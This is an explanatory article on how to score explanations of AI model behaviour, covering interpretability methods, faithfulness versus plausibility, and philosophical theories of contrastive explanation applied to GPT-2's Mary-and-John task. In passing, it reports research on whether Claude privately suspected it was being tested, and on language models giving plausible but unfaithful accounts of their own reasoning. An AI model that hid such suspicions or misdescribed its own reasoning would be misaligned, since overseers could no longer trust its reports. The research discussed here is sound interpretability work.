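# How to evaluate explanations of AI model behaviour, including contrastive explanations

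## What an explanation of a model is and why it is hard to score

An explanation of an AI model is an account of why the model produced a particular output, or of how its internal parts produced it. The field that develops these explanations is called explainable AI or interpretability. It exists because a neural network learns its rules in training instead of having a person write them. The network stores those rules as millions or billions of numerical weights, and a reader can learn very little from the weights alone. People who rely on a model's output, or who audit models for hidden faults, want a shorter, more readable account.

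Evaluating an explanation means measuring how good it is, usually as a number. The field has no standard way to do this. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 362 publications on such measures and sorted them into 41 groups of measures. The measures vary partly because "explanation" can refer to several different objects, and partly because, for all of these objects, the correct explanation is almost never available for comparison.

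### From a text to the next word

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, takes in a text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. One much-studied example is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, continues with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used this example to study the model.

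The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; each name here is one token. It replaces every token with a list of numbers, 768 of them in GPT-2 small, and adds numbers that encode the token's position. These lists then pass through 12 layers. In each layer, attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, which is how anything about "Mary" can reach the end of the sentence. A feed-forward network then transforms the list at each position separately. Both add their results to the existing list, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out:

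list after layer *n* = list after layer *n* − 1 + attention output + feed-forward output

Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and they call the numbers at any such internal point activations. After the last layer the model rescales the list at the final position and multiplies it by a large matrix, which yields one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In the notation of *Notes on the Mathematical Structure of GPT LLM Architectures* (2024), slightly simplified, the probability of token *i* is

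P(*i*) = exp(logit of *i*) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

The division makes the probabilities add up to 1. When one compares two tokens, the sum cancels and only their own logits matter:

P(Mary) / P(John) = exp(logit of Mary − logit of John)

The quantity in the last bracket is the logit difference. Over 100,000 sentences of this type, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 in favour of the correct name, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The correct name was more likely than the other name in 99.3% of the sentences. Its average probability was only 49%, however, and most of the rest went to words that are neither name.

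Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, ran the same model on 300 sentences of the same type and measured its accuracy at 79.7%. The sentences differed somewhat, but so did the scoring, which counted a success only when the first word the model wrote was the right name. "Mary" therefore had to outrank every other word in the vocabulary, not just "John". The choice of alternatives thus affects both the model's measured accuracy and what an explanation of "Mary" has to account for.

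### What counts as an explanation

An input attribution scores how much each input token contributed to the output. The method in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023), for example, splits the logit of the predicted word into a contribution from each input token. For the Mary and John sentence, an attribution might put a large positive number on "Mary" and numbers near zero on "went" and "store". However, separate scores for each word cannot show that the second "John" matters because there is a first one. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes the same problem in fact-checking, where what matters may be that "Rodney" in a claim matches "Rodney" in the evidence. Some attribution methods therefore score pairs of words or phrases.

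Other explanations describe parts of the network itself. A description of a neuron or feature is a short phrase for what makes one unit, or one direction in the activations, respond. To find features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. A public dictionary for one layer of GPT-2 small has 24,576 entries, each with a label written by a language model. For example, the label of feature 17,491 is "references to cryptographic keys and key management concepts".

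A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections proposed as the mechanism of one behaviour. For the Mary and John task, Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads.

A free-text reading describes an activation in ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts sparse autoencoders, which produce components that still need labels, with natural language autoencoders, which produce an English description instead. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built a natural language autoencoder at Anthropic and applied it to the company's model Claude Opus 4.6. They gave the model a couplet that opens "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The reading at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, and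 the model went on to end its second line with that word. Activation oracles are related tools. They are language models trained further to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes versions for four models. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists hallucination, vagueness and a lack of verifiable faithfulness among their known faults.

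Finally, a model can explain its answer in words, either afterwards or by writing out its reasoning first (a chain of thought). When researchers at Anthropic asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

### Behaviour and mechanism

Attributions explain a behaviour, meaning what in the input drove the output. Circuits explain a mechanism, meaning which internal steps produced the output, and feature descriptions and free-text readings name the intermediate states. A model's stated reasons can be about either the behaviour or the mechanism, and the wording often doesn't make clear which.

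The Mary and John sentence shows why the difference matters for scoring. Suppose someone explains the model's answer with the rule "drop any name that occurs twice and give the one that is left". The rule "give the first name in the sentence" also produces "Mary", but if the sentence starts with "When John and Mary went", the second rule produces "John" while the first still produces "Mary". A third rule, "count how often each name occurs and give the one with a count of one", agrees with the first on every sentence of this type, so only evidence from inside the network can separate them, not experiments on inputs and outputs.

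Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the two standards behavioural faithfulness and explanatory faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it yields the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate values match the model's activations at each layer, over a stated range of inputs.

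Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a simple example of evidence from inside a model. Claude correctly names Austin as the capital of the state where Dallas is located. It might have memorised the answer, or it might first retrieve "Texas" and then the capital of Texas. The researchers found features for Texas and swapped them for features for California. The answer changed to Sacramento, which is strong evidence that the model uses the intermediate step rather than only recalling a stored answer.

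### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sharpened the most widely used distinction in the field, between faithfulness and plausibility, which it took from earlier work. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other.

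Claude's explanation that it added the numbers by carrying the 1 is plausible. When Anthropic traced the model's internals, it found parallel paths instead, one that approximates the sum and another that works out the last digit. Few people would find this account natural, but it is the more faithful one if the tracing is right. The company warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation and that its tools may introduce artefacts. Anthropic suggests that the two accounts differ because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide.

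Plausible explanations can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the supposedly important words in a model's input. It highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users find highlighted content words more convincing, so they accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model decided. Sun accordingly lists utility as a third property, alongside plausibility and faithfulness.

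Explanations are dangerous when they are highly plausible but have low faithfulness. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's real reasoning. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) hypothesizes that training on human feedback pushes language models towards this combination. This is reasonable because raters can tell whether a reason sounds good but cannot tell whether it reflects how the network reached its answer.

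### The missing answer key

Ideally, we would score an explanation by comparing it with the correct one, but nobody has the correct explanation for a trained network of any substantial size. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers know every weight, can compute the output for any input and can repeat any experiment exactly, yet still do not understand the system. A complete record of the multiplications that led a model to output "Mary" would be accurate, but it would leave a reader about as puzzled as before.

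Human judgement cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues consider an image model that labels a picture "a bird", with a heat map of the regions that supposedly mattered. If the map highlights an odd region, the model may have relied on the wrong part of the picture, or the map may misrepresent a sound model. A sensible-looking map can also mislead, because a flawed map can make a flawed model look sound.

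Researchers instead test an explanation by working out what else should happen if it were true, and then checking. Moghadasi and Ghaderi did this for the 61 failures among their 300 sentences. Feature 17,491, the one labelled as being about cryptographic keys, was active in 42 of the failures and in only 3 of the 239 successes. Nearly all of this came from sentences in which the object handed over is "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of those 45. This pattern suggests that the word "keys" activates the cryptography feature and that the feature disrupts the choice of name. If so, removing the feature should restore the model's accuracy on these sentences, but accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three right answers to two.

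The explanation is wrong as stated, but the feature may still contribute to the failures. Nine other features tracked failure almost as closely, and some of them could carry the same information once this one is removed. The experiment also did not test a simpler possibility, that the model continues "The keys to" with "the", as in "the keys to the car", which the scoring would count as a failure.

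In other cases the relevant fact cannot be observed at all. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether their readings could reveal that Claude suspected it was being tested when it didn't say so. They could not check this suspicion directly, so they compared readings across inputs. The readings mentioned evaluation more often on test transcripts than on real users' conversations, and less often after the researchers rewrote the inputs to look more realistic. A working tool should produce this pattern, but a tool that only reacted to test-like wording might produce it too.

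Whenever an explanation is tested by its consequences, a false explanation may pass because it shares the tested consequence with the true one, and a good explanation may fail because the test disturbed something else. Different tests also give conflicting results. Sun reports experiments in which models were trained to score well on one measure of chain-of-thought faithfulness and then evaluated on others. The gains did not consistently carry over, which suggests that the measures capture different properties even though all are called faithfulness.

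Jacovi and Goldberg drew a practical conclusion from the lack of certainty. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs, and a hunt for counter-examples will always succeed. They proposed asking how faithful an explanation is, for which model and task and over which inputs. The main tests each give a partial answer:

| Test | What goes in | What number comes out |
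|---|---|---|
| Removing inputs | A text and the words that an attribution ranks highest | Change in the output's probability when those words go, or when only they remain |
| Predicting behaviour | An explanation and a set of altered inputs | Share of the model's outputs that an observer predicts correctly |
| Checking stated reasons | Inputs with a planted cue, and the model's reasons | Of the answers that the cue changed, the share whose reasons mention it |
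| Scoring a feature description | The description and fresh text | Agreement between predicted and actual activations |
| Reconstructing activations | A free-text reading | Fraction of variance explained: 0 for guessing the average activation, 1 for a perfect match |
| Intervening on a circuit | The circuit, and replacement values for the rest of the network | Logit difference from the circuit alone, set against that of the full model |
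| Proof | The weights and a proposed mechanism | A guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy |
| Null control | A case with nothing to explain, such as an untrained network | The score that arises by accident |
| Measuring uplift | People or auditors at work with and without the explanation | Difference in their success rates |

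## Choosing the rival outcome an explanation must rule out

The philosopher Alan Garfinkel argued that an explanation is relative to a set of alternatives. He illustrated this with a story, retold in Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), about a journalist who asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks. Sutton supposedly replied that banks are where the money is. The journalist wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leaving them alone, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. On this view, "why P?" usually means "why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact (the outcome that occurred) and Q is the foil (the rival outcome), and the listener often has to guess the foil.

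An explanation that is good for one rival outcome can be bad for another. Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, but not why India had a famine when other countries with the same drought had none. The Indian government's failure to store enough food might explain that difference.

### One word and three foils

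GPT-2 small continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Someone who asks why might have the other name, "John", in mind as the foil. Or they might mean a name that isn't in the sentence, such as "Alice", or an ordinary word such as "the".

| Property of the word | Mary | John | Alice | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is a person's name | yes | yes | yes | no |
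| It occurs earlier in the sentence | yes | yes | no | yes |
| It occurs twice | no | yes | no | no |

Each foil differs from "Mary" in exactly one row, so each needs a different answer. An explanation of why the model chose "Mary" over "John" has to mention that John's name is repeated, since both names occur in the sentence. For "Alice", repetition is irrelevant, and the explanation has to mention that the model copies a name from the text. Copying alone does not separate "Mary" from "the", which also occurs earlier, in "the store". That explanation has to cover why a name is likely at this point, which is that "gave a drink to" needs a recipient and the sentence has already introduced two people.

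The table lists differences between words, but only an experiment can show whether the model uses them. For example, if copying explains why the model answers "Mary" rather than "Alice", then starting the prompt with "When Alice and John went to the store" should make it answer "Alice".

Wang and colleagues' main measure in their study of this task is the logit difference between the two names, which captures only the contrast with "John". Anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels in the subtraction, including whatever makes the model predict a name at all. A circuit could therefore account for the whole logit difference without explaining why the model did not write "the". Some attribution methods do the same subtraction for each input word and have the same limitation.

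### Contrast classes and causal differences

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. In his theory, a why-question has three parts: a topic P, which is the proposition to explain; a contrast class X, which is a set of propositions containing P and its rivals; and a relevance relation R, which determines what sort of thing counts as a reason. As Miller quotes him, an answer has the form "P in contrast to (the rest of) X because A".

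The question presupposes that P is true and that every other member of X is false. The answer must also be true, and it must be relevant to P in the sense specified by R. If a presupposition is false, the right response is to correct it. For example, if the model wrote "the", nobody can explain why it wrote "Mary" rather than "John".

Van Fraassen lets context determine what is relevant, and the philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that he had no adequate way to restrict what could count as relevant. Lipton's Difference Condition, from 1990, is more definite because it requires a cause. To explain why P rather than Q, we must cite "a causal difference between ...", which consists of a cause of P and "the absence of a corresponding event in the ...".

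In the standard example, Jones had untreated syphilis and developed paresis, a late complication that damages the brain, while Smith had neither. Jones's syphilis explains why he rather than Smith developed paresis, because it was a cause of his paresis and Smith had no syphilis. *Inference to the Best Explanation* adds a third man, Doe, who had untreated syphilis but no paresis. Jones's syphilis does not explain why he rather than Doe developed paresis, because Doe had syphilis too.

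Most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis, so a doctor who knew only that Jones had syphilis would have predicted that he would not develop it. The explanation separates Jones from Smith very well even though it leaves Jones's paresis improbable. Philosophers have disagreed about whether such an answer explains anything, as Sober recounts in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*. Carl Hempel argued in 1965 that a hypothesis cannot explain an event if it gives that event a probability below 0.5. Wesley Salmon and Richard Jeffrey replied that it can, even when the probability is very low.

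Hempel's threshold would give odd results for language models. GPT-2 small's average probability for the correct name was just under one half, so by this standard even a perfect account of the network would often fail to explain the answer. But the same account could explain very well why "Mary" was far more likely than "John". An evaluator therefore needs to measure how probable an explanation makes the fact separately from how well it distinguishes the fact from a given foil.

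### Lewis's account and its problems

The philosopher David Lewis had proposed a different test in *Causal Explanation* (1986). He held that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history, which is far too large to tell in full. A questioner who adds "rather than Q" wants the part that would not have belonged to Q's history if Q had happened instead. In his example, Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington because Monash University in Melbourne invited him. His liking for places with good friends and good philosophy was also a cause, but it would equally have been a cause of a trip to any of the others.

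Lipton objects that this test is too easy to pass. If Oxford had invited Lewis too, the Monash invitation would no longer explain his choice, but it would still pass because it would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. Likewise, Jones's syphilis passes although both he and Doe had the disease, because it would not have been a cause of Doe's paresis. Changing the test to ask about invitations in general, instead of the particular one from Monash, makes it too strict. An invitation of some kind would also have preceded a trip to Oxford, so the Monash invitation fails even when only Monash invited him and it is a good explanation.

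Lewis's test has the same weakness for the Mary and John sentence. The occurrence of "Mary" in the text helped cause the answer "Mary" and presumably would not have helped cause the answer "John", so it passes Lewis's test as an explanation of "Mary" rather than "John". It fails the Difference Condition because the corresponding event is also present: "John" occurs in the text too.

Lipton admits that his account is incomplete. It does not define "corresponding": Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that is irrelevant to why he didn't go to Oxford. The account also works best with two actual cases to compare. When a thermometer's mercury rises rather than falls, the rise in temperature clearly made the difference, but there is no second thermometer in which the temperature didn't rise. Finally, the account gives no rule for handling several differences at once, especially when some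 favour the foil. This gap matters for neural networks, where many components contribute to a logit difference and some push it towards the wrong word.

Lewis argues that nobody can explain why a truly random process gave one result rather than another, whatever the odds, because the actual history of one result is no different from the history the other would have had. Chat systems often draw the next word at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. If such a draw produces "John", a researcher can explain why "John" had a 2% chance but not why the draw landed on it. The network may contain no cause of the slip for the researcher to find.

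### Whether a contrast is only a conjunction

Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that the contrastive question "Why P rather than Q?" means the same as "Why P and not Q?", because it presupposes that P is true and Q is false. If he were right, an evaluator could score explanations of the fact (P) and of the foil's absence (not Q) without needing a separate idea of contrast.

Miller adopts Lipton's argument that explaining "P and not Q" requires more than explaining "P rather than Q". For example, a program might label pictures of small animals by their legs, eyes, wings and other features. It labels one picture "bee", and we know only that the animal has four wings. We can't fully explain the label, but we can explain why it was "bee" rather than "fly", because the program requires a fly to have two wings. A complete explanation of "bee and not fly" would also need the animal's other features.

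In a simpler version of the reduction, one explains P and then notes that P ruled out Q. This fails for the two patients because Jones's paresis did not protect Smith. It also fails when the outcomes do exclude each other. Writing "Mary" as the next word excludes "John", "Alice" and "the" equally, so a single explanation of "Mary" would have to account for why it was written rather than each of the other three, and the table of properties shows that it does not.

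Some philosophers, including Christopher Hitchcock and Michael Strevens, have continued to defend more careful reductions. The disagreement matters less for scoring, because any readable answer about a neural network leaves out most of the causes, and an evaluator needs the foil to judge whether it left out the right ones.

### Miller's definition step by step

Miller turns the Difference Condition into a formal definition with structural causal models. Such a model is a set of variables together with functions that fix the value of each variable from the values of others. In the picture example, the variables are the animal's properties and the program's output:

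| Output | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

The program outputs "unknown" for any other combination. The arrows run from the properties to the output because the definition concerns what causes the program's decision, not what makes a real bee a bee.

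A counterfactual question concerns one case and a hypothetical foil: why did the program label this picture "bee" rather than "fly"? The answer is a pair, consisting of some variables with their actual values and the same variables with other values. It has to meet five conditions:

1. The actual values are at least part of a cause of the fact.
2. The foil is false in the actual case.
3. In some hypothetical case that the model allows, the other values are at least part of a cause of the foil.
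4. The two sets of values have nothing in common.
5. The set of variables is as large as it can be without breaking the other conditions.

All five properties are causes of "bee", because changing any one of them would change the output. The number of legs, the number of eyes and compound eyes fail the fourth condition, since a fly has the same values. That leaves the stinger, which a fly lacks, and the wings, since a bee has four and a fly has two. Miller proves that setting all the differences to the foil's values makes the foil true and the fact false.

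This result suggests a strict test of an explanation, which is whether changing the cause it cites produces the rival outcome. Suppose someone claims that the program chose "bee" rather than "fly" because of the number of legs. If we change the number of legs to eight, the output becomes "unknown", not "fly". Removing the stinger alone also gives "unknown". The program answers "fly" only when we change both the stinger and the wings. If we checked only whether "bee" disappears, we could not distinguish the features that separate bees from flies from those they share, such as the number of legs.

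The third condition also excludes impossible foils. This program has no label for wasps, so no change to the picture would make it answer "wasp", and the only correct reply to "Why not wasp?" is that the program can't give that answer. Likewise, a language model can't produce a name as its next token if its vocabulary splits that name into several tokens.

A bi-factual question asks about two actual cases, such as why the program labelled one picture "bee" and another "fly". Miller calls the second outcome a surrogate because it happened. The third condition becomes simpler, since the other values only have to be part of a cause of the surrogate in its own case. The answer is again the stinger and the wings, but nobody has to imagine a case in which the foil came true.

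The Mary and John task provides a natural pair of this kind. GPT-2 small usually answers "Mary" when the second half of the sentence begins "John gave" and "John" when it begins "Mary gave". The rest of the text is identical, so the giver's name is the only part of the input that can explain the change in answer.

The two cases may also involve two different models, such as a model before and after an update. An explanation can then cite differences between the models' functions as well as between their inputs. Miller also allows the two outcomes to be the same, such as when someone expected the update to change the answer and wants to know why it did not. He found no earlier work on bi-factual questions in explainable AI, though he mentions a study in which intensive care clinicians wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms whose diagnoses might differ.

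The question of what would have been different had the model not written "Mary" has countless possible answers. Lipton points out that a specific foil narrows them by stating what happened instead, and that comparison with a second real case narrows them further by holding fixed everything the two cases share.

Even then, there may be several ways for the foil to come true. In *Rethinking Explanations*, Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues (2026) adapt Lipton's condition to databases of logical rules. In their example, a company hires qualified AI experts, and people count as experts if they either publish or work in AI. Alice and Bob are both qualified, but Alice publishes on machine learning and Bob on pure mathematics. Bob could have got the job by publishing on machine learning or by working in it. Mahmood and colleagues look for explanations that share features across the two outcomes, and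 publishing is also what makes Alice an expert. This partly defines the word "corresponding", which Lipton left undefined, because the corresponding event is now the one that plays the same part in a parallel line of reasoning.

Miller's definition of an explanation, which extends one by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, also leaves out whatever the questioner already knows.

### Easy and hard foils

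The choice of foil determines how much an explanation has to show. Miller describes a program that correctly labels a picture of a crow and highlights the beak, feathers, wings and feet. These features do not explain why it chose "crow" rather than "magpie", since magpies have them too. They would explain why it chose "crow" rather than "bicycle", but so would almost any feature of any bird. Similarly, nearly any remark about names, grammar or copying would explain why a model chose "Mary" rather than "photosynthesis". A foil tests an explanation only if it shares most of the fact's causes, as "John" does with "Mary".

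Adding many foils does not help if most of them are easy. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The explanation "the model copies a name from the sentence" separates "Mary" from all the others except "John", so its average score over the vocabulary would be nearly perfect even though it fails on the one contrast the task was designed to study. Scoring each foil separately reveals this failure and also shows when one explanation covers several foils. For example, "Mary is the only name that occurs exactly once" separates "Mary" from both "John" and "Alice", but not from "the".

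Some measures include a foil that nobody chose. When a researcher removes part of a network and records the drop in the probability of "Mary", the foil is every other token together. Since "John" gets little of the remaining probability on this task, the measure is mostly about why the model writes a name at all. If a removal lowers the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally, probability moves to words like "the", so the probability of "Mary" drops but the difference between the two logits stays the same. Both results are correct, because the logit difference compares "Mary" only with "John".

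Evaluators also need to know whether the fact and the foil can occur together. "Mary" and "John" exclude each other because only one token can come next, but features inside a network can often be active at the same time. If one feature is active and another is not, a good explanation of why the first is active does not explain why the second is inactive, just as explaining Jones's illness does not explain Smith's health, so evaluators need to check the second feature's causes too.

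When the goal is a repair, the most useful foil is usually normal operation. Lipton imagines that his car is belching black smoke and God gives him a complete list of premises from which the smoke follows. Many items on the list are also causes of the car's running at all, and removing one of those might only stop the engine. Asking why the car is smoking rather than running normally is more likely to identify the part to fix. A developer fixing a misbehaving model has the same problem, since a component can be essential to a bad output just by being essential to every output.

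### Guessing an unstated foil

People rarely state the foil, so whoever answers has to infer it. Besch and Gerstenberg tested how people do this in *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’* (2026), using five short scenarios with three variations each. In one scenario, Sally opens a window, and someone asks why. The questioner might mean why Sally rather than Frank opened it, why she opened it rather than leaving it shut, or why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning. The variations changed details such as who wanted cooler air and whether it was hotter outside.

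The study had 200 participants in four groups. One group chose which of the three foils the questioner meant. The other three groups chose among the same alternatives without seeing the why-question. One of them chose what could happen next, before learning what Sally did. Another chose what was closest to what happened, and the last chose what could have happened instead. Besch and Gerstenberg then compared how often each group picked each of the 45 options.

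| Judgement | Correlation with the choice of foil |
|---|---|
| What could happen next | 0.58 |
| What is closest to what happened | 0.62 |
| What could have happened instead | 0.82 |

The last judgement, called hindsight expectation, alone accounted for 67% of the variation in foil choices, and all three judgements together accounted for 72%. People thus seem to choose a foil by looking back from the outcome. However, the three judgements were strongly correlated, and participants could choose only from foils that the experimenters had written. In speech, stress on "Sally" or "window" would often show which foil the speaker has in mind.

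Besch and Gerstenberg put the same questions to four language models and drew 50 answers from each model for every scenario and question. The model's most frequent foil matched the most frequent human choice in 12 of 15 scenarios for Llama-3.1-70B, 10 for GPT-5.2, 6 for Mistral-7B and 5 for Qwen2.5-7B. Random guessing would match 5 on average. For GPT-5.2 and Llama, hindsight expectation was again most strongly linked to foil choice. But when they used a model's own expectations to predict its individual choices, the predictions were worse than assuming that all three foils were equally likely. The results may understate what current models can do, because the models had to answer with a single letter, without writing out reasoning, and the newest of them, GPT-5.2, dates from 2025.

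Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people may need to state the foil when they ask a chatbot a why-question. Anyone who asks people or language models to rate explanations may need to state it too. Two raters can correctly give the same explanation opposite scores if one takes the question to be "why 'Mary' rather than 'John'?" and the other takes it to be "why 'Mary' rather than 'the'?"

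## Deciding what is held fixed

Two raters who agree on the fact and the foil can still score an explanation differently, because they may take different things as known. Someone who asks why GPT-2 small wrote "Mary" has normally seen that it did. The probability of "Mary" is already 1 for them, so no explanation can raise it. If raters judged explanations by how much they raise the probability of the fact, every explanation of a known fact would score zero.

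Evaluators face the same problem when a language model grades explanations by using them to predict an output. A grader that can see the output will predict it perfectly with any explanation or none. Deleting the output may not be enough, since a later line such as "Mary thanked him" can also reveal it. Evaluators therefore need to know how well the grader predicts the output from the transcript without an explanation.

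Van Fraassen's remedy, in *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, is to judge an answer against only part of the background knowledge. That part contains general theories and some particular facts, but nothing that implies the fact to be explained. For the Mary and John sentence, it might contain the sentence itself, English grammar and the general design of the network, but not the word the model wrote. He concedes that neither he nor the other philosophers he discusses can say much about how to select this part, and he leaves that to context.

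The choice of what to hold fixed can determine an explanation's score. The explanation "John's name occurs twice and Mary's only once" is informative for someone who knows that the model avoids repeated names but has not seen the sentence. Someone who has read the sentence learns nothing from this explanation and needs to be told the model's rule instead.

### How van Fraassen grades an answer

An answer should be likely to be true. Here van Fraassen uses everything known, and he rules out any answer that contradicts it.

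An answer should also favour the fact over its rivals, and van Fraassen judges this using only the restricted background. An answer gets the highest marks if, together with that background, it implies that the fact is true and every rival is false. Otherwise, the evaluator compares the probabilities before and after adding the answer. The fact's lowest odds against any rival should rise, and the number of rivals sharing those lowest odds should fall. Van Fraassen gives no formula for combining these two criteria.

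The before-and-after comparison corrects an earlier proposal by Bengt Hansson, who counted an answer as good if it leaves the fact more probable than the average member of the contrast class. Nearly everyone who takes vitamin C recovers from a cold, so "she took vitamin C" passes Hansson's test as an explanation of a recovery, even if the vitamin has no effect. That answer fails van Fraassen's test because people recover just as often without the vitamin.

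Finally, the answer should compare well with other possible answers. Van Fraassen describes a university that admitted a smaller share of women than of men, although each department admitted both at about the same rate. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. "Janet is a woman" seems to explain why the university rejected her until we learn that she applied to the history department. Once we know her department, her sex makes no difference to the probability of rejection, so her choice of department "screens off" her sex and is the better answer.

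Screening off is a poor guide inside a neural network, however. The complete activations after one layer determine everything that happens in later layers, so they screen off all the earlier activations. An explanation that cites the last layer's activations would therefore always rank best, even though it explains very little. Van Fraassen notices this difficulty for deterministic processes in general and concludes only that an answer is better in some respect if it screens off another answer and is not screened off by it.

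### When the fact becomes less likely

An answer can favour the fact over a rival while making the fact itself less probable. Suppose an observer has read the Mary and John sentence but not the model's answer, and considers three possible next words. We then tell the observer that the model avoids names that occur twice, but that it often writes "the" after "gave a drink to". The observer's probabilities might change as follows:

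| Next word | Before | After | Odds of "Mary" against this word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary (P) | 0.4 | 0.3 | – |
| John (Q) | 0.4 | 0.1 | rise from 1 to 3 |
| the (R) | 0.2 | 0.6 | fall from 2 to 0.5 |

The absolute score, which is the change in the probability of "Mary", is −0.1, so the explanation seems to have made things worse. A contrastive score against "John" shows a large improvement, because the odds of "Mary" over "John" have tripled, raising the logit difference by about 1.1 (ln 3). A contrastive score against "the" shows that the same explanation is harmful.

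Van Fraassen's verdict depends on the contrast class. The lowest odds rise from 1 to 3 if the class contains only "Mary" and "John", but fall from 1 to 0.5 if it also contains "the". The absolute and contrastive scores can disagree only because there is a third possible outcome, whose probability can also change. With just two possible outcomes, the odds of one against the other rise exactly when its probability does.

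In van Fraassen's example there are 1,000 possible outcomes. Before the answer, the fact and nine rivals each have a probability of 0.099, and the others have almost none. After it, the fact has a probability of 0.09 and each of the 999 rivals has about 0.001. The fact has become slightly less likely, but its lowest odds against any single rival have risen from 1 to about 99. The number of rivals at those lowest odds has also risen, from 9 to 999, which is worse by his second measure. He plainly considers the answer good, so the odds must matter more to him than the number of rivals.

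Van Fraassen also allows for cases where an effect doesn't show in the overall probabilities. In an example by the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, smoking raises the chance of heart disease both among people who exercise and among people who don't. If smokers exercise more, their overall rate of heart disease may be no higher than non-smokers'. Van Fraassen says that "Tom smokes" still favours "Tom has heart disease", because it does so in whichever group we put him. We need to hold exercise fixed to see the effect.

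### Removing the outcome from a belief state

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors developed a similar idea independently of any contrast class. As Gärdenfors (1980), in *A Pragmatic Approach to Explanations*, puts it, an explanation has to increase the "belief value" of the fact in a non-trivial way, relative to what someone knows. Páez (2008), in *Artificial explanations*, sets out the version from Gärdenfors's 1988 book. We start with a person's present beliefs, which include the fact E, and remove E to get a hypothetical earlier state. If B is the person's present degree of belief and B⁻ the degree of belief in the hypothetical state, then an explanation X must meet two conditions:

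B⁻(E given X) > B⁻(E)

B(X) < 1

For Gärdenfors, X explains E if X makes E less surprising to someone who does not yet believe E, and the person is not already certain of X. X may contain both general statistical statements and particular facts. Its explanatory power is the amount by which it raises the probability of E for someone who does not yet believe E. In the example with three words, the statement about repeated names and "the" lowers that probability by 0.1, so it explains nothing by this definition, even though it sharply separates "Mary" from "John".

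Removing a belief is difficult because other beliefs may imply it. Gärdenfors (1990), in *An epistemic analysis of explanations and causal beliefs*, concludes that his theory reduces the problems of explanation and causality to how to remove beliefs. For causes, he suggests keeping all beliefs about earlier events. Applied to a chatbot's answer, that would mean keeping beliefs about the prompt and removing those about the answer and everything after it. But a researcher who has also recorded the activations would have to remove beliefs about them too, even though they come before the answer, because they determine it.

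Páez argues that Gärdenfors has described evidence for a fact rather than an explanation of it. An old sailor who has watched the tides for years is almost certain that the tide will rise at noon. Newton's theory of gravitation will not make him any more certain, but it will explain why the tide rises. Conversely, a tourist in the Sahara who learns that the barometer is falling will expect a storm, but the barometer does not explain the storm. Páez adds that people often have no initial degree of belief to compare with, for example about whether it rained in the Azores today.

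An experimenter can avoid the Azores problem by measuring how well observers predict an output before they see the explanation. The other two objections also apply to AI models. If observers can already predict nearly everything a model does, a correct account of its mechanism will barely improve their predictions and so will score low. The same measure can give a high score to a description that only correlates with the output, as the barometer does with the storm.

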